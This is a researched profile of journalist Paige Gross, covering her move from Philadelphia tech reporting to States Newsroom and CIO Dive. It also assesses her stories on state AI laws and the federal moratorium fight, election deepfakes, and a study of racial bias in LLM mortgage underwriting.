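# Paige Gross: career and reporting on artificial intelligence

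## Who is Paige Gross, and how did she come to cover AI?

Paige Gross is a Philadelphia-based journalist who covers the business use of artificial intelligence for CIO Dive, a trade publication for chief information officers, the executives who run a company's technology. Chris Roush (2026) announced her appointment on 6 April 2026 in *CIO Dive hires Gross to cover enterprise tech and AI*, on Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. CIO Dive's *Paige Gross* page gives her title as enterprise AI reporter and lists 121 articles, the latest from 5 November. Her *Microsoft 365 outage underscores enterprise resiliency issues* (2026) followed on 13 November.

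Until 2026, Paige Gross was national technology reporter at States Newsroom, a US nonprofit network of news sites covering state government. Other outlets may republish its stories, and two of them carry outdated biographies of her. Hoptown Chronicle's *Paige Gross* page introduces her as a reporter on the technology industry for States Newsroom, and Tri-Cities Business News, a business journal in Washington state, has almost the same text.

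### From crime reporting to technology

Gross studied journalism and history at Temple University in Philadelphia, where she edited the student-run newspaper, The Temple News. She then covered crime and breaking news for two years at NJ.com, a New Jersey news site. In a 2023 farewell column, she recalled that the job involved murder trials, weekend shifts and many evenings, and that by May 2019 she was looking to leave.

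She left for Technical.ly, a news organisation covering local technology economies, which hired her as lead reporter for its Philadelphia edition (also called Technically Philly). Technical.ly gave her starting date as Monday 10 June 2019 and pointed readers to a story she had already written about the acquisition of InstaMed. In the same notice, Gross said she liked Technical.ly's wish to make "the traditionally exclusive fields of tech and business feel accessible".

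Gross wrote in her farewell column that in her last interview for the job, Technical.ly's chief executive, Chris Wink, asked why she wanted to be a tech reporter. She told him that she had no special desire to be one. She had taken one coding class at university and barely passed it. The job attracted her because she could write about smart people in an industry that changed constantly and would keep supplying new stories. In her first weeks she searched the web for the meaning of "seed round" (an early investment in a startup) and for whether Python was a language. She also wondered whether a woman in her 20s would get interviews with corporate chief executives.

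The Philadelphia newsroom was small. Talking Biz News quoted Wink's plan to add a full-time reporter, who would join a managing editor, the editor of a sister site called Generocity, and Gross. Much of Gross's work was local business news. Her Technical.ly stories from the last two months of 2021 included ones about Spark Therapeutics' plan for a $575 million gene therapy centre on Drexel University's campus, the city's shortage of laboratory space, and rising office rents in the University City district.

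The stories from 2020 and 2021 on Generocity's *Paige Gross* page cover the city's online portal for COVID-19 vaccines, the school district's dashboard of cases, a Comcast pledge of $1 billion over ten years for digital equity, and $50,000 in grants to three nonprofits that teach digital skills. They are closer to her later work at States Newsroom because they deal with who gets to use a technology and what it does for them.

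Technical.ly promoted Gross to senior reporter in the spring of 2022. Roush (2022) reported on 9 May in *Gross becomes senior reporter at Technically Philly* that Gross would keep some daily reporting and spend more time on trend stories and longer pieces.

By her own count, she wrote nearly 1,400 stories in four years. Coding languages, hardware and software gave those stories their news hook, she wrote in her farewell column, but "the people-focused angles are what drove my coverage". She was proudest of her reporting on labour. After receiving many reports about women leaving their jobs, she wanted to know what that looked like in Philadelphia. She also asked how technology companies could make room for autistic people. When the pandemic arrived, about a year after she started the job, she began writing as much about how people felt about work as about the software they used for it.

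The column doesn't mention AI, although it appeared about six months after the release of ChatGPT. Technical.ly described a gathering of Philadelphia startup founders, which Gross photographed, where many quickly named ChatGPT or similar tools when asked which technologies excited them. Ted Mann, cofounder of an app for collectors, was looking at ways to use the technology, and Aaron Vontell's gaming company had already put it into its product. Like any technology reporter, Gross had encountered AI by 2023, but nothing she wrote on leaving suggests that she meant to specialise in it.

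### When she joined States Newsroom

Gross left Technical.ly in early June 2023. Roush reported in *Gross departing Technically Philly after four years* that her last day would be a Friday, and named no new employer. Technical.ly's *Author Archives* page lists her as on staff from 2019 to 2023.

Some accounts mistakenly say she started at States Newsroom in the same year. The mistake likely comes from Roush's notice, *States Newsroom hires Gross as national tech reporter*, which goes directly from her four years in Philadelphia to the new post, as if one had immediately followed the other, and circulates without a date. The copy on Talking Biz News uses a portrait whose file address contains "2023/05", the month before she left Technical.ly, so the site probably first used the picture for her departure and later reused it. The address shows when the photograph was uploaded, not when she was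 hired.

The better evidence suggests that Gross joined States Newsroom in 2024. The network's advertisement for the job was online in May of that year, and her earliest known stories for the network date from July. The advertisement could have stayed up after the job was filled, so it isn't conclusive by itself, but together with the July stories it makes early summer by far the most likely start. No dated hiring notice has been found to confirm the exact day.

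There is no dated published work by Gross from June 2023 to the summer of 2024. Her *Paige Gross* profile on Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with sources, is the only clue to what she did in that period. In it, she described herself as a freelance writer, reporter and editor who also advised individuals and companies on content and media relations. The profile credits her with one undated article in Smart Cities Dive. She may have been freelancing during the gap, but the profile is undated and its heading gives her States Newsroom title, so the description could apply to a different period or overlap with the staff job.

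### The States Newsroom post

Gross took on a new kind of beat for States Newsroom. In the job advertisement, the network argued that most coverage of the technology industry and generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other material) appeared in industry publications that state policymakers and ordinary readers across much of the country never saw. It wanted someone to report on the industry and on technology policy in language that people who were not tech-savvy could understand.

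The job advertisement listed AI first among the subjects the reporter would cover more, ahead of broadband access, online privacy and cybersecurity. The clearest explanation for how Gross came to cover AI is that she applied for, or accepted, a job in which it was already a large part of the brief. The employer also wanted someone interested in how technology shapes everyday life, including children's mental health, which was close to the approach she had described in her farewell column a year earlier.

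States Newsroom asked for weekly trend and feature stories plus shorter news updates, with a combined minimum of five posts a month. Even if Gross often exceeded that minimum, she had far more time for each story than on her local beat in Philadelphia, where she had written about 29 a month. The job also involved working with editors in the states to connect a development in one capital with similar ones elsewhere.

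Some of her stories ran on Stateline, a service that reports on policy trends across the states and moved from Pew to States Newsroom in 2023. Nieman Lab (2023) quoted Stateline's editor, Scott Greenberger, on the case for such a service. He said a reporter who watches a single statehouse may not realise that a bill there is part of something bigger, since national groups push the same agendas in several states at once. His argument applies well to technology law, because state legislators drafting AI bills often work from another state's text.

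A renewable grant paid for the position through 30 June 2025. The advertisement did not name the donor, and no known later announcement does. The donor's identity would be worth knowing because Gross covers an industry with a great deal of money to give away, though there is no sign that the grant influenced her reporting.

Gross kept the job after the grant's end date. Route Fifty's *Paige Gross* archive includes a story, credited to States Newsroom, on the $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, which many foreign technology workers use to enter the United States. President Trump imposed that fee in September 2025, nearly three months after the grant was due to run out. It is not public whether the donor renewed the grant or the network found the money elsewhere.

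### How her stories reached other outlets

Gross's name appears on many sites that never employed her because her stories are republished. States Newsroom publishes its national reporters' stories on News from the States, which collects work from across the network, and its state sites can run them too. Outside outlets may then reprint them with credit.

Her story on electric cars shows how the network's reporting reaches a local newsroom. Qwoted lists the original under States Newsroom with the date 9 March and the headline *Electric vehicle industry will persist, experts say, despite Trump funding cuts*. The story is from 2025, in the first months of the new administration. The Hoptown Chronicle, a local news site in Kentucky, ran it under her byline with a summary about carmakers' long planning times and growing competition from abroad. The site did not have to pay Gross, who is in Philadelphia,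 for the story.

Gross wrote for the whole States Newsroom network, but other outlets sometimes credit her work to one of its state sites. Tri-Cities Business News, for example, says her work appears in the Washington State Standard, the network's Washington site. A reader who saw only that credit might take her for a statehouse reporter in Olympia.

Specialist outlets also republished her work. Route Fifty, a publication for people in state and local government, lists 13 of her stories, including a comparison of how California and Colorado were approaching AI legislation. It credits ten to States Newsroom and three to Stateline. Because of reprints, anyone counting her articles by searching for her name will count many of them more than once, and a reprint may carry a later date than the original.

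There are no published figures for how many people Gross's reporting reached. According to the job advertisement, the States Newsroom network had 39 state news sites, and its stories had drawn more than 150 million views and almost 100,000 reprints in the previous year. Those totals cover the work of all its reporters in a year before Gross arrived, so they show the size of the network she was joining but not her share of its audience.

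### The move to CIO Dive

Roush's April 2026 notice described Gross as coming to CIO Dive from States Newsroom, which suggests that she had worked there for nearly two years. The notice gave no reason for the move. It is unclear whether States Newsroom replaced her. No announcement of a successor has come to light, but the network may have divided her beat among its existing staff.

CIO Dive is an industry publication with a professional readership, the sort of outlet States Newsroom had complained about in its job advertisement. Gross's output rose again there. By early November, her page listed 121 articles, or about 17 a month since her hiring was announced, more than three times the minimum States Newsroom had asked for. Her subject narrowed from technology and its regulation in general to what companies do with AI.

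## What did she report about state AI laws and attempts to block them?

Congress has never passed a general law on AI, so states have written their own. Gross covered these laws in three stories for States Newsroom. The first, from July 2024, surveys state laws. The second, from May 2025, compares California and Colorado. The third, published seven weeks later, reports that the Senate refused to stop states from enforcing such laws.

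### The survey of July 2024

Gross published *States strike out on their own on AI, privacy regulation* on 18 July 2024. Heather Morton, an analyst at the National Conference of State Legislatures, told her that lawmakers had introduced more than 300 AI bills in the first half of the year. By then, 28 states had passed nearly 60 laws.

Gross sorted the laws into seven groups. In the largest group, 15 states had laws that mostly set up councils or working groups to study AI and advise on its use. Twelve states had data privacy laws that affect AI systems, and eight had laws on AI in election campaigns. Only four had laws requiring disclosure of AI use, and another four had laws against discrimination by AI systems. The total of nearly 60 laws therefore overstates how much states were restricting companies. The grouping is also rough, since Gross put Colorado's new AI act under collaboration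 and oversight but elsewhere in the story described it as a measure against consumer harm and discrimination.

The main voice for regulation was Krista Griffith, a Democratic state representative in Delaware who had sponsored the state's data privacy act and a bill to create an AI commission. She asked how she could appeal if an algorithm's mistake led to her being denied a mortgage. Logan Cerkovnik, who runs the Denver company Thumper.ai, gave a developer's view. He thought Colorado's act was well-intentioned but "wide-reaching", and asked whether the state was moving from regulating actual discrimination to regulating the risk of it.

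Andrew Gamino-Cheong, a cofounder of Trustible, told Gross that a patchwork of state laws might push Congress to act. Trustible's software helps organisations comply with AI rules, so new rules are good for his business. Congressional Republicans did take up the patchwork in 2025, but they tried to suspend the state laws without replacing them with a federal law.

### California and Colorado

By 13 May 2025, when Gross's *California v Colorado* (2025) was published, state legislators were introducing AI bills much faster. She cited an NCSL count of at least 550 AI bills introduced in 45 states and Puerto Rico since the start of the year. The NCSL gave matching figures in a press release that Mass Insider (2025) reposted. Many bills never become law. In all of 2025, 38 states adopted or enacted AI measures, according to States Newsroom's *States will keep pushing AI laws despite Trump's efforts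 to stop them* (2025).

The Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205), which Governor Jared Polis signed in 2024, was the country's first comprehensive state AI law. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those used in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a home or a loan. It mainly addressed algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful unequal treatment that results from an automated system's decisions.

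Gross explained that developers would have to give certain information about a system to the businesses deploying it, and outline the risks of algorithmic discrimination. For example, a company selling software that ranks job applicants would have to tell employers how the ranking might disadvantage some groups. Her 2024 story also mentioned a duty to report instances of algorithmic discrimination to the state attorney general.

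The act also placed duties on employers, which Gross's 2025 article hardly mentions. The law firm Jenner & Block explained in *What's Next for State AI Regulation* that developers and deployers both owed a duty of reasonable care. A company could therefore come under the act without making any AI of its own, and omitting this makes the opposition from Colorado businesses harder to understand.

Even supporters of the act expected to amend it. When Polis signed it, he said some parts might need to be more specific. Robert Rodriguez, the state Senate majority leader and a sponsor of the act, told States Newsroom that he had worked with industry and civil groups on a clean-up bill, SB 318. The legislative session ended on 7 May without agreement, so the original act was still due to take effect in February 2026.

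Arsen Kourinian, a partner at the law firm Mayer Brown, gave Gross an example of the drafting problem. The act exempted AI used for "narrow procedural tasks" but didn't define the phrase. Software that files job applications by date would presumably qualify. It is less clear whether software that sets aside incomplete applications would, since it affects who gets considered.

Gross used Colorado and California to compare one broad law with several narrow ones. Ryan Thompson, a technology lawyer at Hogan Lovells, said a single framework has the advantage of giving everyone the same terms and obligations. But he warned that a broadly written law could be hard to implement, and said narrower laws might be clearer about particular parts of the industry. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, preferred to go step by step because a law that covers too much may lose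 its focus. She was sponsoring one bill on children's use of chatbots and another on automated decisions. Kourinian said the lack of a comprehensive law left California in "limbo", dealing with AI through various laws written for different contexts.

Kourinian and Thompson work for large commercial law firms, and Jeff Le, who also appears in the story, runs a technology policy consultancy. Bauer-Kahan and Rodriguez were defending their own legislation. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, an advocacy group, had helped develop SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Gross described the technology industry's fear of falling behind foreign competitors but didn't quote any technology company or trade association. She also didn't quote anyone an automated system had turned down for a job or loan.

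Gross wrote in the article that a large majority of Californians supported SB 1047, including 64% of voters working in the technology industry, but she did not name the poll. Pollsters can get very different answers about an unfamiliar bill depending on how they describe it, so it matters who ran the poll and how they worded the question.

### Was SB 1047 similar to Colorado's law?

Gross called SB 1047 a "similar, wide sweeping bill". Both measures placed duties on AI developers and faced the objection that they would hold back innovation, but they dealt with different dangers and covered different companies.

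Unlike Colorado's act, which applied based on how someone used a system, SB 1047 would have applied to the models that were most expensive to build. The law firm Baker Botts gives the threshold as $100 million in training costs. The bill would have required safety testing to find out whether these models were likely to cause mass deaths, endanger public infrastructure or enable severe cyberattacks.

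A small company with a cheap program for ranking job applicants could fall under Colorado's act but would be far below the threshold in SB 1047. The developer of a very large model would have had to test it under SB 1047 even if no employer or bank used it. The think tank New America had already pointed out in *What U.S. Policymakers Should Know about California's and Colorado's AI Legislation* (2024) that the two states were approaching AI "quite differently".

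Gross described SB 1047 correctly in her next paragraph, so a careful reader could see how it differed from Colorado's act. But calling the bills similar weakens her comparison, because it suggests that California had rejected what Colorado accepted. Newsom's veto was weak evidence of whether California would regulate discrimination by algorithms. Bauer-Kahan's bill on automated decisions was closer to Colorado's act, and Gross pointed out that resemblance.

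California has since adopted rules of both kinds. Newsom signed a law on the most advanced models in September 2025, and regulations on automated decisions under the state's privacy law take effect on 1 January 2027, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explained in *A view from DC*.

### The moratorium and the 99-1 vote

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can sometimes bar states from regulating a subject altogether. This is called preemption. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

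Gross's *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*, published on 1 July 2025, covers the end of that attempt. She wrote that Republican senators first proposed the ten-year ban, but it began in the House. The NCSL had written to the House Energy and Commerce Committee about it by mid-May. KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general* describes 40 attorneys general from both parties urging Congress to drop the ban as the House Budget Committee prepared for its hearing.

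Republicans were trying to pass the Senate version through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but excludes provisions that are not really about the budget. A plain ban on state AI laws would have been vulnerable under that rule, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tied it to federal broadband funding, which a state enforcing AI laws would risk losing. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, then allowed the ban to stay in the bill. The amount of money at risk remained in dispute, and MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* describes a debate over whether states could also lose access to larger infrastructure funds.

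Gross wrote that the broadband condition was added the weekend before the vote. It was probably older, because Raw Story's *'Reject this': State lawmakers beg Congress to ditch key megabill provision* mentions the parliamentarian's approval when the ban was still set to last ten years.

Over that last weekend, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worked out a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws, including ones that protect children or limit deepfakes. But by Monday night, 30 June, Blackburn was cosponsoring an amendment with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, to remove the moratorium, and the Senate passed the amendment 99-1. Gross did not explain why Blackburn changed her position.

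Gross quoted two people at length, and both welcomed the result in written statements. Cantwell said states could keep fighting robocalls and deepfakes while Congress worked on a national framework. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology policy group, said the vote reflected how unpopular unregulated AI was with voters and legislators in both parties. Gross quoted the moratorium's supporters only once, in a phrase from Cruz, who said in May that he planned "a regulatory sandbox for AI" to prevent states from overregulating.

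The moratorium had opponents in both parties. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers urge Congress to reject AI regulation moratorium* reported that 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent had signed a letter against it. But the 99-1 margin makes the Senate look more united than it was, because once the compromise had collapsed, senators who favoured preemption had little to gain by voting for a provision that was going to lose. Less than five months later, Republicans were promoting preemption again, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

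### The federal AI plan

Gross returned to the subject on 23 July 2025 in *Trump's AI Action Plan removes 'red tape' for AI developers*. In the plan, the administration suggested that the federal government end funding to states "with burdensome AI regulations", while leaving them free to pass laws that were not "unduly restrictive". The full headline describes the plan as punishing states that act alone. This overstates the plan, because these were recommendations and no state had yet lost money.

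Gross quoted Trump, his AI adviser David Sacks, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. This time she quoted nobody representing the states. She gave one clause to the order often called the "woke AI" order, which bars the federal government from buying AI with "partisan bias or ideological agendas". No separate story by her on that order has been found.

She also wrote about state limits on police use of facial recognition and cities' guidelines for employees who use AI, in stories that Route Fifty republished.

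### One national rule or fifty state ones?

One argument against a patchwork of state AI laws is the cost of compliance. A company that sells the same product nationwide has to check it against each state's definitions, notices and deadlines. Large companies can spread the legal bill over many customers, but startups can't. Engine, a group that represents startups, argued in *State Policy Update* that Colorado's act would subject most AI startups to many of the same requirements as well-funded incumbents.

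A state with strict AI rules can also affect companies and customers elsewhere, because developers may not want to build a separate product for it. Gross reported that Trump said at the launch of his AI plan that "three or four states" could slow the industry down. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, told States Newsroom that the White House was concerned about states regulating interstate commerce. Supporters of a single national rule also say that delays in the United States would help China.

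The first argument for state protection is that people like Griffith's mortgage applicant need a way to discover and challenge an algorithm's mistake, and no general federal AI law provides one. The 40 attorneys general called it "irresponsible" to impose a broad moratorium while Congress was failing to act. States can also try different approaches and correct them. If a rule turns out badly in one state, the others can avoid it, whereas a bad national rule applies to everyone. Liz Larson, a Democratic state senator in South Dakota, told States Newsroom that overriding state laws would keep states from learning those lessons.

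Many defenders of state laws would welcome a federal one. Bauer-Kahan told Gross that she would favour a federal approach but didn't expect this Congress to deliver what her constituents wanted. The disagreement is mainly over whether states should give up their laws before a federal replacement exists, and how strong that replacement should be.

The complaint about differing rules is well founded. From January 2027, an employer using hiring software in both California and Colorado will face two legal tests. According to Zweifel-Keegan, California's rules will apply if the software substantially replaces human decision-making, while Colorado's will apply if the software's output has more than a trivial influence on the outcome. California also generally requires a way to opt out or to appeal to a human reviewer, and Colorado requires an explanation after a refusal and a chance to correct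 wrong data. These differences are a good reason for a common standard, but a much weaker reason for a moratorium that puts nothing in place of the state rules.

### What has happened since

The Colorado AI Act never took effect. Legislators failed to agree on changes in a special session in the summer of 2025 and postponed the start to 30 June 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department then challenged the act in court. On 27 April 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, as Scace (2026) reported in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) says that Colorado rewrote the act before any court had ruled on the suits. The accounts are compatible if the second means a final ruling, because a temporary order does not settle whether a law is valid.

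Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It drops the broad risk-management system in favour of notices, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. The privacy group EPIC complained that the change removed many safety and testing requirements. Thompson's warning to Gross that a broad law might be hard to implement has held up well.

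The new law is due to apply from 1 January 2027, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asked that businesses be given at least twelve months after the final rules are published.

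Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. Madyson Fitzgerald of Stateline, not Gross, wrote the States Newsroom story about the reaction. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" laws. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. Brianna Titone, a Democratic sponsor of Colorado's act, dismissed the order as "hot air". Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology took the threat more seriously, saying the order was clearly intended to discourage oversight, though he expected legislators to carry on. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

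Congress still hasn't passed a preemption law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Within two weeks, 203 legislators from 42 states had signed a letter opposing that provision, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from Senator Michael Moore's office.

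The two representatives' later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the businesses that use AI. Under that wording, California's law on advanced models looks more likely to be blocked than most of Colorado's, so the difference between these two kinds of law, which Gross called similar, now has practical consequences.

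On 19 November, Trahan proposed changing the bill to "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep stronger protections. Broadband Breakfast reported that Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the prospects for that version. Congress would still have to settle who decides whether a state's law is stronger than the federal one.

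## What did she report about AI's effects on the public?

In August 2024, less than three months before the presidential election, Gross wrote about how AI might affect the information voters received. *AI will play a role in election misinformation* (2024) opens with a video that circulated in June, during Utah's Republican primary for governor. It appeared to show Governor Spencer Cox admitting to the fraudulent collection of ballot signatures. The video was a deepfake, which is AI-made or AI-altered media that shows a person saying or doing something they did not.

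### The election warnings and what followed

Most of the warnings in the story came from Tim Harper, who worked on elections at the Center for Democracy and Technology. He said AI could "supercharge" the speed, frequency and persuasiveness of existing false stories. He also worried about small campaigns that few outsiders would notice. Someone could combine public phone numbers with data on polling places, then text voters the night before the election to say that their polling place had moved. The text would look genuine because it would name the correct original location.

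Michael Kaiser, whose organisation Defending Digital Campaigns provides cybersecurity tools to campaigns, expected more misinformation as election day approached, because there would be less time to debunk it. Brandon Amacher of Utah Valley University was more restrained, comparing AI's likely role to that of social media in 2008, which was influential but not yet overwhelming.

Gross also described misinformation that did not come from a malicious campaign. Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, gave users false information that Kamala Harris had missed the ballot deadline in nine states. The error stayed up for more than a week.

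The Cox video helped prompt a pilot project between Amacher's university and the company SureMark Digital. Candidates for Congress in Utah could get a free credential that tied their identity to what they published, and a browser extension would show viewers a green check or a red X. The people who praised the project in the story were running it or selling the technology, and the project had no results yet. The story's tips for spotting fakes, such as looking for an extra finger or a blank background, are less reliable now because image and video generators have improved.

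Gross returned to the subject three days after the election in *How tech impacted "the information environment" of the 2024 election* (2024). This time she interviewed only Harper. He thought people had been too quick to call AI's impact overblown, and pointed to two Russian disinformation efforts from the final weeks of the campaign. One falsely accused Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, of sexual misconduct, and the other was a video of election officials ripping up ballots. Gross calls the video a deepfake but doesn't say what part AI played in the Walz allegation.

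Her other example of AI in use is also weak. A North Carolina group of 2,000 people was using EagleAI to find voters whose ballots it could challenge. Gross described EagleAI as a database that scrapes public voter data, which could be done without AI. Much of the rest of the article is about social media companies relaxing their rules and campaigns paying influencers without viewers knowing. Harper suggested that people might remember 2024 as "the influencer election".

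Kaiser's warning about timing held up, at least on Harper's account, and Russia did keep trying to influence American voters. But the broader fear of a flood of AI fakes did not come true. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* found no such flood, although other misinformation about vote counts, postal ballots and voting machines went viral. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that traditional sources of influence had overshadowed generative AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* argued that political misinformation is not an AI problem. Among the people Gross interviewed in August, Amacher came closest to anticipating these findings.

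Harper's fear about misleading texts is harder to judge. The November story doesn't address it, and researchers can count viral videos far more easily than private messages sent to a few hundred phones.

In 2026, the Utah Valley University institute behind the pilot released a study that found deepfakes could sway opinion as effectively as real media, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. This doesn't contradict the 2024 reviews, because a deepfake can change a viewer's mind in a study and still have little effect on an election if few undecided voters see it.

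### State deepfake laws

Gross touches on deepfake laws mainly in her election coverage, and no story of hers devoted to them has been found. In August 2024, she wrote that state laws on AI in elections mostly banned certain AI-made material or required a disclaimer. A federal bill against deceptive AI-made media of candidates was pending at the time.

States still take those two approaches. Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* (2026) cited a National Conference of State Legislatures count of about 29 states with election deepfake laws in effect. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) reported that Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set number of days before an election, while Maryland bans them all year. The other states require disclosure. Colorado and Utah require more detail than most, such as who made the deepfake and how they edited it.

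KSL, citing Ballotpedia, gives a slightly higher figure of 31 states that had enacted such laws by April 2026. The difference may be due to California and Hawaii, where courts struck down the laws on First Amendment grounds.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2839 on 17 September 2024, and federal judge John Mendez blocked it on 2 October. According to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present*, the law banned knowingly and maliciously distributing certain deceptive election material within 120 days before an election, and in some cases for 60 days afterwards. MultiState quotes part of the court's reasoning, which refers to false speech that causes a legally recognised harm, such as voter intimidation. A law against fake messages that stop people voting would therefore be easier to defend than a general ban on deceptive videos of politicians, and Harper's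 text about a moved polling place would be a better target for it than the Cox video.

California also lost a law that barred platforms from hosting deceptive political deepfakes. Both states have since turned to measures that don't single out elections, Axios reported. Part of California's AI Transparency Act, which requires disclosure of AI-generated images, took effect on 3 August 2026. KUER's *It's too late for the midterms, but Utah lawmakers want AI out* (2026) noted that Utah legislators were discussing the Cox video again that month, too late to change the rules for the midterms.

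Congress has acted on sexual deepfakes but had passed nothing on political ones by September 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes*. President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025, making it a crime to publish intimate images without consent. Platforms had a year to set up a removal process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*. They must take down a reported image within 48 hours. WashU Law's *Explicit Images* notes that the act leaves state laws on such images in place.

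### The mortgage experiment

On 10 October 2024, Gross published *As AI takes the helm of decision making*, about the risk that automated decisions repeat old discrimination. It opens with a test at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, in which chatbots assessed 6,000 sample mortgage applications and treated Black applicants worse than otherwise identical white applicants.

The study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024), used 1,000 real loan applications from 2022. The researchers made six versions of each, combining two races (Black and white) with three credit scores (640, 715 and 790), and sent all 6,000 to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. They asked it whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to charge, between 3% and 10%. Since the versions of a loan differed only in race and credit score, the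 researchers could attribute any gap between Black and white applicants with the same score to the race label.

GPT-4 Turbo was 8.5 percentage points less likely to recommend approval for a Black applicant and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher on average. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher for the same chance of approval. The gaps were widest for applicants with low scores, high debts or small deposits.

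The researchers then repeated the test, but told the model in each question to "use no bias" in its decision. The approval gap disappeared, and the interest rate gap fell by about 60%, from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points.

Gross got the main result right, but several details are wrong or incomplete:

- She wrote that the instruction left "virtually no discrepancies". That is true of approvals but not of interest rates. The likely source is Lehigh's press release, *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024), which said the bias "virtually disappeared".
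- She wrote that the chatbots labelled Black and Hispanic borrowers as "riskier". The models gave only a decision and a rate, so they labelled nobody. In the press release, the word describes applications with weak finances, where the bias was greatest.
- She said white applicants were 8.5% more likely to be approved. The gap was 8.5 percentage points, which works out at nearly 10% more likely.
- She suggested that lenders no longer collect data on race. They do collect it, for later checks on fairness, but may not use it to decide on a loan.

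She also listed the models in the study without naming GPT-4 Turbo, which produced the main figures. This matters because the models' approval rates differed widely. GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 74% of white applicants and 42% of Black ones, while a 2023 version of GPT-4 approved 87% of both. A small Llama 3 model from Meta approved everyone. But Bowen and colleagues found that all eight models recommended higher average interest rates for Black applicants.

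The researchers told the models each applicant's race, which a real lender would be unlikely to do. Donald Bowen, one of the researchers, told Gross that race could affect a decision even without that label, because credit scores and postcodes can reflect past discrimination in jobs, housing and lending. This is a reasonable concern, but the 8.5-point gap doesn't measure it, because the experiment varied only race and credit score.

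In the rest of the article, Gross showed that the problem extended beyond mortgages. The tutoring company iTutorGroup had paid $365,000 to settle a case over hiring software that allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Derek Mobley was suing the software company Workday, alleging that its system had discriminated against him because of his race, age and mental health. Utah had passed a law requiring human review when courts use algorithmic risk scores in decisions about bail, sentencing or parole. Gross listed four states with laws against algorithmic discrimination, but for Colorado she cited an older law and left out the broader Colorado AI Act.

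### What later tests found

The Lehigh figures describe models available in early 2024. In slides for a January 2026 conference, the same researchers reported results from subtler signals of race (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2026). When only an applicant's name suggested their race, the approval gap shrank to 1.3 percentage points and the interest rate gap to 0.10. When the signal was a city with a large or small Black population, the approval gap was too small to distinguish from chance. These tests are closer to the information a bank's software might receive, and they suggest a much smaller direct effect than the headline number in Gross's story.

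In the 2025 version of the paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, the researchers also compared the model's recommendations with the outcomes of real loans. They found no significant difference in how often Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments, but the model recommended higher rates for Black borrowers when given their race, even after the researchers accounted for credit quality. A lender that followed this advice would treat Black borrowers unfairly, with no sign of a difference in risk to justify the higher rates.

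Other researchers disagree about how far an instruction can solve the problem. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), which also tested mortgage applications that differed by race, warns against relying on prompt changes alone.

Newer evidence suggests that a model can give fair answers while keeping the associations that could make it unfair. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) used 1,500 pairs of applications that were identical except for names associated with Black or white Americans. Their main model, Google's Gemma 3, showed no racial gap in its decisions. They then measured the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two sets of names. When they amplified that difference and added it back at certain points in the network while the model was running, nearly all of the decisions they tested were reversed. The effect ran mainly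 in one direction, which differed between models.

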